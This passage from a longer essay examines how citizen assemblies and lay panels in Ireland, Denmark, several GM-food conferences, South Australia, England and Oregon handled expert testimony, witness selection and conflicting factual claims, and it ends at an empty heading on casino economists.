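| How far a woman's reproductive autonomy extends | Moral | Two ethicists | Yes |
| Whether Ireland should keep the article | All three | 17 campaign groups and representative bodies | Yes |

Experts may still have contradicted each other in answers to questions, but Laffoy deliberately never scheduled two of the 25 to give rival answers to something that could be checked. She told the committee that because the factual witnesses were neutral, members didn't have to consider whether personal views lay behind the information. She and her advisers judged in advance whom members could trust, so members had much less of that judging to do. The Assembly is therefore weaker evidence about how laypeople choose between rival experts than its fame suggests.

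Fact and value were also hard to separate in the medical sessions. The January programme used the term "fatal foetal abnormalities", while Laffoy had also used "life limiting conditions". In the Citizens' Assembly's *Chairperson's Opening Speech* (2017) for that weekend, she acknowledged that people on each side thought the other's term was biased. A consultant has to use some term for the diagnosis, so even an accurate medical talk may lean towards one side.

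The forecast of what courts might do later probably affected the result more than any other single piece of technical evidence. Members had to decide whether to delete the article or replace it with words giving parliament power over abortion. One difference was that, after deletion, a court might still find that the unborn had implied rights. The barrister Brian Murray explained the legal consequences of each option, and two other lawyers spoke that morning on related questions. Members chose replacement. Duffy's *'Fair, balanced, impartial'* reports that Laffoy thought concern about implied rights may partly explain this choice. A senator at the same hearing said there had been confusion at the Assembly about the difference between repealing and amending.

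### The votes and the referendum

Members voted in April 2017 on a series of ballots:

- 87% voted against keeping Article 40.3.3 in full (79 votes to 12).
- 56% preferred to replace or amend it rather than delete it (50 to 39).
- 57% wanted the new text to leave the matter to parliament rather than settle it in the constitution (51 to 38).
- 64% said that abortion without restriction as to reasons should be lawful, though most of them wanted a time limit.

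They also voted on twelve specific grounds. Support ranged from 72% for socio-economic reasons to 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, with 89% support for rape as a ground.

A parliamentary committee then took further evidence and concluded that the article should be removed (Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). On 25 May 2018, about 66% of voters approved replacing it with a clause letting parliament regulate abortion, which is close to what the Assembly had recommended.

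Many politicians had thought the Assembly far more liberal than the country, but the referendum suggests they were wrong. The result is decent evidence that the members resembled the electorate, but weak evidence of whether they understood the medicine or the law. Testifying to the committee, in remarks reported by the Irish news site The Journal, the obstetrician Sabaratnam Arulkumaran called the Assembly's report an impressive achievement by people who weren't healthcare specialists. His praise is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what members believed.

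It is also unclear how far the testimony changed anyone's mind. When asked whether attitudes had shifted over the five weekends, Laffoy said she hadn't noticed a change in mood. That was one person's impression, and she wasn't sitting at the tables, but it is consistent with most members having arrived in favour of reform.

The record shows one gap in the facts presented to the Assembly. Laffoy told the committee that the Assembly hadn't sufficiently covered abortion pills. After the Assembly had prepared its report, Ireland's health service published figures showing that fewer women were travelling to the UK and the Netherlands for abortions, while more were contacting online pill providers. Members had asked to hear about the UK, and the organisers had supplied speakers on it, but the shift to online providers had already begun.

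### The quarrel over the witness list

The loudest complaints were about two speakers at the February weekend, Patricia Lohr and Gilda Sedgh. Lohr was medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service (BPAS), a charity that provides abortions, including to Irish women. Sedgh worked at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation in New York, and spoke about abortion worldwide. The Pro Life Campaign objected to both. The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens' Assembly not balanced* reports that the campaign's spokeswoman, Cora Sherlock, also complained of a "glaring omission" because members weren't hearing from people who thought the Eighth Amendment had been good for Ireland. She wanted a full weekend for such views, with testimony from parents of children with Down syndrome.

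Other critics went further. The Life Institute, another anti-abortion group, said that the Assembly had "lost all credibility". The columnist O'Brien wrote in *Citizens' Assembly is being misled on abortion* that inviting Lohr was like asking a tobacco company to compare two brands of cigarette. In March, the representative of Family & Life (2017) told the members that the group had always had grave reservations about the process. It seemed to him that the government had set up the Assembly to ease the way to a referendum.

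Laffoy replied that she had looked for experienced specialists who had taken no public position on the amendment, and had asked speakers with ties to one side to keep to a factual account, according to the state broadcaster, RTÉ. She also said that members had asked for this material and that leaving it out would have been a "serious omission", according to The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair defends presence of abortion advocates*. The Journal quoted her admitting to members that balance "can be difficult to achieve in such a highly contested and controversial area".

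Her point about members' requests is weaker than it sounds, because the organisers chose who would speak on the subject members had requested. In her opening speech in February, she said members wanted more information about abortion abroad and in the UK, "and so we have invited" the speakers. The organisers could have met a request to hear about the UK by inviting an official statistician or a hospital doctor with no connection to BPAS, and one of the two British speakers was in fact a hospital consultant.

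On the other hand, BPAS treated Irish women and knew things about their care that a neutral academic might not. Members could also see where Lohr worked, though it was harder for them to notice what she might have chosen to leave out.

The complaint about omission is harder to answer. Senator Rónán Mullen raised it again at the parliamentary hearing in September 2017, saying that some of the experts weren't neutral and that the Assembly had ignored the thousands of lives the amendment had saved. Whether a foetus counts as a life in the relevant sense is a moral question, but demographers could try to estimate how many more abortions Irish women would have had without the amendment. None of the 25 professionals' talks was about this. Eight groups opposed to abortion got ten minutes each in March. By then, however, members had spent most of four weekends with speakers whom the chair had introduced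 as impartial, and they may well have given advocates less credit.

The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly was not 'misled' on abortion, says judge* reports that Laffoy told the same hearing the process was fair, balanced and impartial and hadn't misled anyone. Mullen also found it "disturbing" that members were still asking at the end how doctors carry out abortions. The Assembly's secretary, Sharon Finegan, answered that they had received that information twice. Both accounts can be true, since people forget much of what they hear in a lecture, and a member who asks again may want to be sure before voting.

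### What members asked about

In *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, Müller, Kennedy and Maher (2023) used the recordings to measure whether members took up what the experts had talked about. They collected over 380,000 words of automatic captions from YouTube, covering 64 expert presentations, 24 question sessions and 19 other items, such as opening addresses and votes. A check of about 34,000 words found an error rate of only 0.7%. They left out the topic of fixed-term parliaments because the Assembly had held too few sessions on it.

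The researchers then ran the captions through a topic model, a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. In the abortion sessions, one group concerned the trimesters of pregnancy and another concerned travelling abroad for an abortion. The program does not use the words' meanings, so the researchers read examples and labelled each group. They tried between 4 and 20 topics for each subject and settled on 10 for abortion, 9 for climate change, 8 for ageing and 7 for referendums.

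The model estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. A talk might be 80% about trimesters and 20% about human rights. For each talk, the researchers found the question sessions among the next five agenda items and recorded each topic's largest share in any of those sessions. They could then test whether a topic took up more of the questions when an expert had spent longer on it.

When an expert spoke almost exclusively about one topic, the model predicted that the topic would fill about half of a following question session (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.7). Opening addresses and procedural items had no such effect. The result held when the researchers used the average share instead of the largest, dropped each subject in turn, or cut the texts into 500-word pieces. They conclude that experts structure the discussion without dominating it.

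The figure of one half probably overstates how much members followed the experts, because experts do most of the talking in a question session. Müller and colleagues examined four sessions by hand and found 50 questions and 69 answers in about 18,500 words. If the experts supplied most of those words, some of the measured influence is experts returning to their own specialities. Members would also naturally ask experts about their specialities, such as asking a pensions economist about pensions.

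A larger limit here is that a topic model measures attention and can't measure belief. Suppose one economist tells members that a carbon tax will cut emissions and another says it won't. Both use much the same words, so the model puts their talks under the same topic, and a question session about carbon taxes counts as a response to both. A member may also ask about a claim because they think the speaker is badly mistaken. Finding out whom members believed would require asking them, as researchers later did in a Finnish experiment.

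The private table discussions are missing too. The researchers use the question sessions as a stand-in and point out that 63 of the 69 answers they coded (91%) addressed the question directly. This shows that the experts weren't evasive, but the questions may not reflect what people said at the tables, where a group might have rejected a speaker's claim without asking anything.

Members responded less to female experts than to male experts. Müller and colleagues took each expert's main topic and subtracted its share of the talk from its share of the question session. An expert who spent 90% of a talk on a topic that then filled 50% of the questions would score −0.4. Women scored about 0.22 lower than men, after allowing for their professional background, the subject and the time between the talk and the questions. A second method, closer to the one behind the main result, also found a weaker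 response to female experts. Women gave only 23 talks, and the researchers couldn't tell why the gap arose. If the gap is real, it is a problem for a panel that has to choose between experts, because a speaker's sex has no bearing on whether the testimony is correct.

The two methods give different results for academics. On the subtraction measure, academics scored about 0.24 lower than speakers from other backgrounds. The second method also estimated lower influence for academics, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. Müller and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, yet they recommend that assemblies invite more practitioners, partly because of academics' lower influence. Even a clear result wouldn't have supported that advice by itself, because members talking more about what practitioners say isn't evidence that practitioners are better informed.

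### Which climate proposals reached the ballot

Muradova and colleagues looked at what members adopted, which is a closer measure of what they believed than the questions they asked. Fifteen experts spoke at the climate weekends, along with six people who described their own experience, such as getting colleagues to recycle or founding a company to redistribute surplus food. The Assembly then made 13 recommendations, including higher taxes on carbon, a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, an end to subsidies for peat extraction, and a new independent body to put climate change at the centre of policy. Each passed with at least 80% of the vote. The government's 2019 plan included many of them, but not the most controversial ones on agriculture.

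Two of the researchers listed each speaker's proposals and scored them from 0, if the idea never reached the ballot, to 3, if it appeared almost exactly as the speaker had put it. Coders also watched every presentation twice and rated it against six principles from a handbook for climate scientists, such as speaking confidently, using real-life examples and telling a human story. The researchers then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each speaker between 0 and 1 for how well a description such as "effective communicator" fits, and searches for combinations of descriptions that successful speakers share. The method suits a group of 21, which is too small for ordinary regression.

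In the simplest model, two kinds of speaker got a high proportion of their proposals onto the ballot:

- effective communicators who made many proposals (eight speakers)
- speakers who made fewer proposals, which other speakers tended to repeat (three speakers)

Another model separated experts from people speaking about their own experience. Experts did well with many proposals, and the others with a few. One speaker made four proposals about food waste, a topic nobody else mentioned, and two of the proposals reached the ballot.

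Muradova and colleagues say that effective communication is necessary for success. Their simplest model doesn't fully support this, since its second route to success covers three speakers and doesn't require them to communicate well. In another model they report, men succeeded when others repeated their proposals, whether or not the men communicated well, while women succeeded when they communicated well and made proposals that others didn't repeat. This fits the later finding about female experts, but the model's consistency score, which measures how reliably the combination goes with success, was 0.74, below the researchers' minimum of 0.75.

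The effect of repetition has at least three possible explanations. Members may remember a proposal better when they hear it several times, or they may reason that an idea several experts support is probably good. The proposal may also have already been popular in Irish debates about climate, where both the speakers and the members picked it up. Muradova and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, but they note that the most repeated proposals were general ones, such as wind energy and electric vehicles. One speaker got five of nine proposals onto the ballot, and other speakers had repeated four of those five, in some cases as many as seven times.

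If members did treat repetition as evidence, Goldman's point about copied opinions applies, because specialists in one small country's climate policy may well have drawn on the same reports.

The result on communication is also ambiguous. The effective speakers may have had better arguments, and the researchers say their design couldn't assess argument quality. But one of the handbook's principles is to lead with what is known, which the researchers coded as a focus on certainties. An expert who spends her time explaining what is still unknown would therefore tend to get a lower rating, even if her forecast is more careful. Some members did prefer plain speech. One wrote at the end of the climate sessions, "Lock the scientists away and get the practitioners to the forefront".

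### Later Irish assemblies

Four more assemblies followed, on gender equality (2020–2021), local government in Dublin (2022), biodiversity loss (2022–2023) and drug use (2023). In 2026 the Citizens' Assembly website listed none in operation.

The assemblies' arrangements for experts seem to have changed little. *Reflections from the field*, a paper on the chair's role that cites research from 2026, describes the chair working with a steering group elected by members. The chair also reviews outside submissions with an expert advisory group so that the programme includes relevant views. The 2017 climate sessions already had both groups. The most visible change came during the pandemic, when the gender equality assembly moved its meetings online and members questioned experts by video.

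## Consensus conferences and citizens' juries on contested technologies

In Ireland, the chair and her advisers decided which experts would speak and avoided scheduling factual experts against each other. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, gave its lay panels more of that control. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

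The Board adapted the format from the United States, where panels of specialists had assessed medical technologies since 1977. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, writes that the Danes changed it radically by putting laypeople at the centre. They wanted to tell policymakers more about the social context of new technologies and to start an informed public debate, neither of which requires a panel to find out which experts are right.

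### How a Danish conference works

Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, sets out most of the procedure, and the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences* describes its last stages:

1. The Board appoints a planning committee of six to eight specialists, who have to keep the range of disciplines balanced.
2. It recruits a panel of 14 to 16 laypeople, taking account of their social and demographic backgrounds.
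3. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares introductory material, and the committee approves it.
4. The panel meets to prepare, usually over two weekends. Members draft their own questions and choose experts from a list the committee has drawn up.
5. The experts answer the questions in public. An open session follows with all of them present, so that members can return to earlier answers and ask for clarification.
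6. The panel withdraws with a facilitator to write its report, often working into the early hours of the morning.
7. The experts read the report for technical errors, but they don't comment on the recommendations.
8. The panel presents the report to parliament and the public at a press conference.

Members have to agree on the text. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, notes that they aren't meant to reach agreement by majority vote or bargaining.

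The seventh step lets experts reply to the panel's report, but only to correct technical errors. This works well for clear mistakes, such as confusing two chemicals. It is harder to apply when the panel writes that a risk is "poorly understood", because one expert might call that a technical error while another considers it accurate. Someone then has to decide whether the statement is a matter of fact or judgement, and the experts have an interest in the answer.

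### What control of the questions gives a panel

An expert who chooses what to talk about can keep to what she knows well. If a panel asks a plant scientist who will pay when a modified crop spreads into a neighbour's field, she has to answer, admit that she doesn't know, or visibly change the subject, and members can learn something from any of these. They also hear several experts respond to the same question, which makes disagreements easier to see. In Oregon, by contrast, the campaigns on each side bring their own case to the panel.

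Blok studied a four-day conference that the Board held in May 2003 on environmental economics, which puts prices on things like clean air and wildlife so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting them. The subject was already political because Denmark's right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money" and had set up an institute to do such analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted.

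Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The most effective critic was an environmental sociologist, who proposed setting the discount rate at zero. The discount rate is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. At 3% a year, damage of 1,000 kroner a century from now counts as about 52 kroner today, but at zero it counts as the full 1,000. The proposal would have made the economists' method unworkable, and in arguing against it, they revealed that they disagreed with one another about the right rate.

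In its report, the panel accurately recorded that the specialists disagreed about the discount rate, which a lay panel can establish by listening to them. Members didn't work out the correct rate, and could hardly have done so, since the choice depends partly on how much people today owe to future generations. The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful tool under certain conditions, and asked economists to state their uncertainties publicly and leave ethical questions to politicians.

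Blok thinks the critics who most influenced the panel were the sociologist, some of whose points reappeared almost word for word in the report, and a natural scientist who spoke about uncertainty. Both understood the technical methods they were criticising. Members made less use of the speakers from an ethics council and a conservation group, who knew less about the economics. Favouring the better-informed critics looks sensible, but Blok also describes the scientist as well-spoken, authoritative and internationally recognised, so his manner and reputation may have helped as much as his knowledge. Blok could watch only the public sessions, and had to infer whom members trusted from what they wrote.

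The panel had put its questions about ethics and culture in a separate block, which also gave the economists some protection. They mostly answered technical questions, while other speakers dealt with values. Blok argues that this helped to hide the value judgements in the economics. Although the panel wrote its own questions, it relied on a briefing and a list of experts that others had prepared. The organisers also limited the panel by asking about the method's strengths and weaknesses rather than whether Denmark should use it, and their background material assumed that the method would become more influential.

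### Panels on genetically modified food

In the late 1990s, several countries held consensus conferences on genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. These conferences are useful to compare because different organisers put much the same subject to different laypeople using a similar procedure. France held one in June 1998. Denmark, Canada and Australia each held one in March 1999, and *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared those three.

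*Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) is the broadest comparison. It covers lay panels in France, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland, using consensus conferences where possible. The panels' recommendations were "almost always" more cautious than the views common among the people governing them. Dryzek and colleagues call the panels "precautionary" because they wanted protection against harms that nobody had yet demonstrated, and the governing elites "Promethean", after the Titan in Greek myth who gave humans fire, because of their confidence in technology.

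Dryzek and colleagues think there are good structural reasons for the gap between panels and governments. One plausible reason is that ministers have to answer for jobs, exports and investment, while panel members don't. If the gap is structural, panels will often tell governments things they don't want to hear, and Dryzek and colleagues ask why governments keep sponsoring them. They believe lay panels can help to justify policy only where officials have moderated their own outlook, and give Denmark as an example.

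A pattern that appears in six countries is hard to blame on a single biased organiser, but the exercises did differ. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, found that the potential of such panels differed greatly between the political systems of Denmark, France and the United States. Levidow (2022) examines how the framing of the issue and the line organisers drew between lay and expert roles shaped exercises on GM crops in Denmark, Germany, Britain and France. If organisers ask a panel to weigh risks against benefits, it may never discuss whether farming needs the technology.

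Recruitment also matters. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?*, with about 670 public meetings. According to Evans and Plows, most of these meetings drew people who had chosen to come, many of whom were already involved in the issue. The organisers therefore also recruited 77 people to match the population and put them into ten discussion groups. Their views differed from those of the people who had chosen to attend the public meetings. The consensus conferences selected their members, so activist turnout alone can't explain their caution, though members still had to be willing to give up several weekends.

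### A mistake about risk, or a different weighting of uncertainty?

A supporter of GM food could say that the panels got the science wrong. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, note that this was a common explanation for public opposition, since scientific assessments had identified no risks unique to GM crops. Later assessments have mostly agreed on food safety. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though they did consider weeds that had evolved herbicide resistance a serious farming problem. The evidence so far is therefore against any panel member who predicted in 1999 that approved GM foods would make people ill.

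But a cautious recommendation isn't the same as that prediction. Suppose that people approve a product when its benefit B is larger than the probability of serious harm p multiplied by the size of the harm H:

B > p × H

Suppose an official and a panel member agree completely about the risk. Both put the probability of harm, p, at 0.5% and the size of the harm, H, at 1,000 on some common scale, so the expected harm is 5. The official, thinking of exports and farm incomes, puts the benefit at 10 and approves. The panel member, who expects to pay the same for the same bread, puts the benefit at 1 and refuses.

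Gaskell and colleagues found signs of this in survey data on Europeans' attitudes. Some people seemed to weigh risks against benefits, but others rejected technologies that offered no benefit, largely regardless of how they saw the risks. More information about safety wouldn't have changed the second group's views much. The respondents were members of the general public who hadn't spent days questioning experts, so the survey suggests an explanation for the panels' caution but doesn't confirm it.

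People can also disagree about how far to trust an estimate of p. British officials had spent years giving assurances about BSE, or mad cow disease, which vets identified in 1986. *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the government and the cattle industry treated BSE as much like scrapie, a sheep disease assumed to be harmless to humans. By June 2014, 177 Britons had died of the human form of BSE. Someone who remembered those assurances had good reason to treat a low official estimate of a new food risk as less certain than it sounded, although the failure over BSE was not evidence that GM crops in particular were dangerous.

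In a British research briefing, Adams et al. went further, arguing that many ordinary people understand uncertainty well and are, if anything, ahead of many scientists in seeing the need for precaution. That may be true of uncertainty in general, but it doesn't show what these panels' members believed about GM food.

How members weigh harms against benefits probably explains much of the panels' caution, and factual error explains some of it, but nobody can work out the proportions from the reports. A panel's recommendation combines the probability of harm (p), its severity (H) and the product's benefit (B). Organisers could separate these by asking members privately, before they write anything, how likely they think each harm is and how much the product is worth to them. Researchers could then check only the likelihood estimates against later evidence.

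### Nuclear waste in South Australia

The South Australian citizens' jury of 2016 had to judge a financial forecast. In May that year, a public inquiry, the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission, concluded that the state could safely increase its nuclear activities and recommended that it pursue a plan to store and dispose of other countries' used nuclear fuel. The government then consulted the public in three stages, according to *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, an article by the industry news service World Nuclear News. A first jury of 50 people chose the issues that everyone needed to discuss. More than 200 public sessions followed. A second jury, of over 350 people by the news service's count, had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

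World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that more than 100 witnesses appeared, including specialists in safety, economics and the environment, as well as community and Aboriginal representatives. Two-thirds of the jurors didn't want to pursue the plan "under any circumstances", and a third supported continuing under some conditions. The jury said it had too little information to say yes, that Aboriginal people hadn't consented, and that it lacked confidence in the economic case.

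The last reason can be compared with expert opinion. The economic case came from one study by Jacobs, an engineering consultancy, which estimated that disposing of 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste would cost A$145 billion. The plan's profits depended on what other countries would pay to avoid building their own facilities, and nobody had yet asked them for commitments. A state parliamentary committee hired specialists to review the study. In Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016), they calculated how the profit on each tonne varied with the price:

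| Price per tonne (A$ million) | Profit before royalties to the state (A$ million) | Profit after royalties (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 (high) | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 1.75 (baseline) | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 (low) | −0.05 | −0.22 |

The project loses money at the low price, and at the baseline price a cost increase of about 30% would wipe out the profit after royalties. The reviewers called the estimates of what countries would pay "overly general and optimistic", and said it would be premature to decide on the project's viability from this study alone. Their review is dated 11 November, five days after the jury reported, so the jurors couldn't have copied it. The jurors had noticed a real weakness in the expert case before the committee received its review.

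A cue about credibility may have helped them. On 3 November, Mark Parnell, a member of the state's upper house, raised a news report from that morning about two of the people who wrote the business case. He identified them as the president and vice-president of an association that promoted underground storage of nuclear waste (Parliament of South Australia, *Legislative Council*, 2016). This doesn't show that their figures were wrong, but the royal commission had not commissioned another business case to compare them with.

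The reviewers didn't share the jury's conclusion. They thought the project could be profitable under some conditions and that the study was a reasonable basis for further investigation. Whether to investigate further depends on what it costs. Parliament of South Australia's *Parliamentary Procedure* (2016) records a member reading out comments by a critic of the plan, who cited testimony from Jacobs' own project manager that firming up the business case would take six years and A$300 million to A$600 million. Supporters expected benefits of more than A$100 billion. A 0.6% chance of gaining A$100 billion is worth A$600 million, before allowing for the decades it would take to arrive. Doubt about the forecast is therefore not quite enough to justify refusing the plan under any circumstances. A juror would have to think the forecast almost worthless or have some other objection, and the lack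 of Aboriginal consent was a serious one.

Dennis Hood, who chaired the parliamentary committee, argued similarly in Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2017) that a jury with too little information to say yes hadn't given a definite no. Every other member of his committee opposed going further. Hood also answered the jury's worry about the state's "clean, green" image by observing that jurors had happily eaten Lindt chocolates from a factory near a nuclear reactor. This is a fair point about reactors, but choosing to take the world's nuclear waste might affect a place's reputation differently.

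Hood cited a government survey in which 43% of South Australians supported a waste facility and 20% were undecided, which leaves about 37% against. The jury was much more hostile. The testimony may have turned people against the plan, or opponents may have been more willing to spend their weekends on the jury. World Nuclear News complained that the supposedly random jury was weighted towards people who had opted in. The industry had an obvious interest in discrediting the verdict, but every panel that relies on volunteers has this problem, and it is impossible to tell from the final vote how much self-selection affected this one.

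### Two English juries on explanations from AI

In 2019, researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ran two five-day citizens' juries on artificial intelligence, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. The organisers asked jurors to suppose that AI systems which can explain their decisions make more mistakes than those which can't. Jurors then chose between three systems with different balances of accuracy and explanation in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme.

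Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) found that jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two. A stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, while a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Explanations can also help people find out whether a system is biased. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume.

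The organisers had supplied the levels of accuracy, so the jurors were mostly deciding a question of value, not choosing between experts who disagreed about a fact. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is itself disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in the same year that for many important decisions, a model simple enough for people to understand can be about as accurate as an opaque one. If this is true of recruitment, for example, the jurors were choosing between accuracy and explainability when they could have had both. Running the exercise in a second city wouldn't reveal this, because both juries started from the assumption that the trade-off existed.

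### What follows when panels agree

Agreement between panels is evidence that the procedure is consistent, though not necessarily accurate. If six groups of strangers in six countries reach similar conclusions about GM food, the result probably doesn't depend on one forceful member or one poor facilitator. But panels that draw on the same briefing, the same published research or the same recent food scare can all be wrong together, and adding more panels then helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. The GM panels had different witnesses, but they met within a few years of one another, during the same international controversy.

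A verdict that panels nearly always give also provides a government with little evidence about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose that lay panels recommend caution about 95% of the technologies that turn out to be harmful and 90% of those that turn out to be safe. Someone who thinks a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful should raise that estimate only to about 21% after a panel recommends caution. The recommendation may still be a good guide to what the public values.

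Those percentages are invented, and lay panels don't object to everything. The 471 Koreans recommended finishing two nuclear reactors, the Danish panel gave economists a qualified yes, and the English jurors were willing to accept a machine's stroke diagnoses without an explanation. The English jurors could easily see how they might benefit, which fits the idea that the GM panels were cautious partly because they saw so little benefit. Four subjects are too few to establish this, particularly when the formats differed so much.

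A better test would be to run several panels on the same technical dispute, each with a different planning committee, briefing and set of witnesses. Members would record their factual beliefs separately from their recommendations. If the panels still agreed on the facts, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to a shared source. If they disagreed, the organisers could look for the testimony that had led them to different conclusions.

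## How panel members in Oregon and Scotland weighed conflicting evidence

In Oregon, researchers recorded members of two CIR panels as they discussed rival experts among themselves and gave reasons for accepting one claim and doubting another. Nobody recorded the table discussions at the Irish assembly, and Blok could watch only the public sessions in Denmark. The Oregon procedure also let each side of a dispute attack the other's evidence, which the Irish organisers had mostly avoided.

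### The Oregon procedure

Oregonians can put proposed laws and constitutional amendments to a statewide vote. The state legislature created the CIR in 2009 to help voters judge these measures, and a state commission picks which ones to review. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw (2023), the commission considers a measure's fiscal impact, whether it would amend the constitution, and whether there is money for a review. The organisation Healthy Democracy runs the panels.

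In 2012 each panel had 24 registered voters, whom the organisers drew by lot and matched to the electorate. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*, describe the five-day programme:

- **Monday:** members learn about the process and the measure.
- **Tuesday:** advocates for and against the measure present their cases and rebut each other.
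- **Wednesday:** members hear witnesses they have called and work in small groups.
- **Thursday:** the advocates make their final presentations, and members draft their findings.
- **Friday:** members write the arguments for and against, review the whole statement and hold a press conference.

Oregon prints the panel's one-page statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters before the election. Unlike a Danish panel, the Oregon members could publish their disagreements. The 2012 statements began with separate arguments from the members who supported the measure and those who opposed it, followed by a list of findings with the number of members who agreed with each.

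Panel members heard two kinds of witness. Each advocate team prepared in advance and argued for one side. Members chose the other witnesses, called background presenters, from a list that gave each person's expertise, job, relevant affiliations and any position on the measure. Members therefore knew something about the background presenters' interests before choosing whom to hear.

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) report in *Empowering Voters through Better Information* that in 2014 the organisers cut the panels to four days and 20 members and dropped the background presenters, although a few panels still heard one neutral witness. This saved money but removed the people best placed to explain why the two sides' experts disagreed.

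### Claims that members thought they could check

*Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) analysed the recordings and transcripts of the two panels from August 2012. One considered Measure 82, which would have allowed privately owned casinos in a state where Native American tribes already ran their own. The other considered Measure 85, which concerned the "kicker", a rebate that returned the excess to taxpayers when Oregon's tax revenue came in more than 2% above the official forecast. The measure, which voters later approved, assigned the corporate share to schools instead.

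Rountree chose the five most prominent factual disputes on each panel and followed them through the week, looking for moments when members explained why they believed or doubted something. He didn't count how often they gave each reason, so his analysis is good evidence of which reasons members used but weaker evidence of how common each one was.

On the first day, facilitators spent 45 minutes on an imaginary dispute about demolishing a historic courthouse, and asked members what makes information strong and reliable. Both panels produced long lists that included neutrality, relevance, clarity and being up to date. The lists hung on the walls all week, but Rountree found that what he calls verifiability came to dominate, meaning that members favoured claims they believed could be checked. They didn't always check these claims themselves, and often accepted a document, a count or a named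 source as enough.

The standard worked well in a dispute over the state's agreements with the tribes. Opponents of private casinos said the agreements prohibited them. Members kept asking for proof, and one demanded "a hard copy". A state official supplied one tribe's agreement, which released the tribe from running a community benefit fund if Oregon amended its constitution to allow casinos. Members correctly saw that this clause did not prohibit casinos, and they decided against the tribal advocates. They may then have gone slightly too far in telling voters that none of the agreements with the nine tribes contained a prohibition, since Rountree mentions only this one example.

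On the kicker panel, members asked whether the measure would guarantee more money for schools. A lawyer for the legislature emailed that it wouldn't. One member thought that relying on an email was like citing Wikipedia, but another persuaded the group to trust it by saying that emails are legal documents. The group was right to trust the email, because the lawyer was well placed to know the law. But the argument that persuaded them was poor, since an email from someone who wasn't well placed to know would have been just as much a legal document.

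Under this standard, members also accepted a claim that may have deserved more scrutiny. They disagreed over whether ending the rebate would affect businesses. Some defended the claim that it would not, on the grounds that it came from a named body, the Sierra Institute of Applied Economics, and one said that having a source made it "factual". But a named source only tells readers where to look, and someone still has to examine how the institute reached its answer.

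The two panels' statements, published by the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), give the number of members who agreed with each finding:

| Disputed question | What members had to go on | What members told voters | Number agreeing, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the state's agreements with tribes prohibit private casinos? | The text of one agreement | They don't | 24 |
| Does Measure 85 guarantee more money for schools? | An email from a legislative lawyer | It doesn't | 24 |
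| What would private casinos do to Oregon's economy in the long run? | Conflicting forecasts from two economists | Economists disagree | 22 |
| Would private casinos reduce tribal casinos' income? | The same forecasts and other conflicting testimony | They "could" | 20 |
| Does the rebate affect business decisions? | A claim from a named research institute | It doesn't | 18 |

Members were unanimous on the two legal questions, which can be answered by reading a text. Of the ten findings about the kicker, the claim about business decisions had the least support, so some members probably saw that a named source wasn't enough to establish it.

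### Biased witnesses

Goldman thought a novice could learn a good deal from an expert's interests. The Oregon members also paid attention to interests, but they rarely treated bias as a reason to exclude anyone. When the kicker panel considered calling a witness from the Oregon Education Association, they agreed she was "very biased" in favour of the measure, but noted that she knew about school budgets and could answer a question about reserve funds. One member added that they had heard mostly from the other side, and another said her bias wasn't a problem as long as they knew her position.

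A former police chief testified to the casino panel about crime and opposed the measure. Several members complained that she was biased, but they said they rejected her statement because it lacked supporting facts. Rountree suspects that members gave bias less weight because they needed answers and few people could provide them. He also observes that they called almost any information they distrusted "biased", which made the word less useful for telling witnesses apart.

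This approach is sensible when a biased witness brings something members can check. The tribal advocates had an obvious interest in keeping private casinos out, but that didn't change what the agreement said. The approach offers less protection against selective evidence. An advocate can make ten accurate, sourced statements and leave out an eleventh that supports the other side. In Oregon the other side could supply the missing fact on Tuesday and again on Thursday. That is a strong argument for adversarial hearings, but it depends on the opposing team knowing about the fact and wanting members to hear it.

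### The two casino economists

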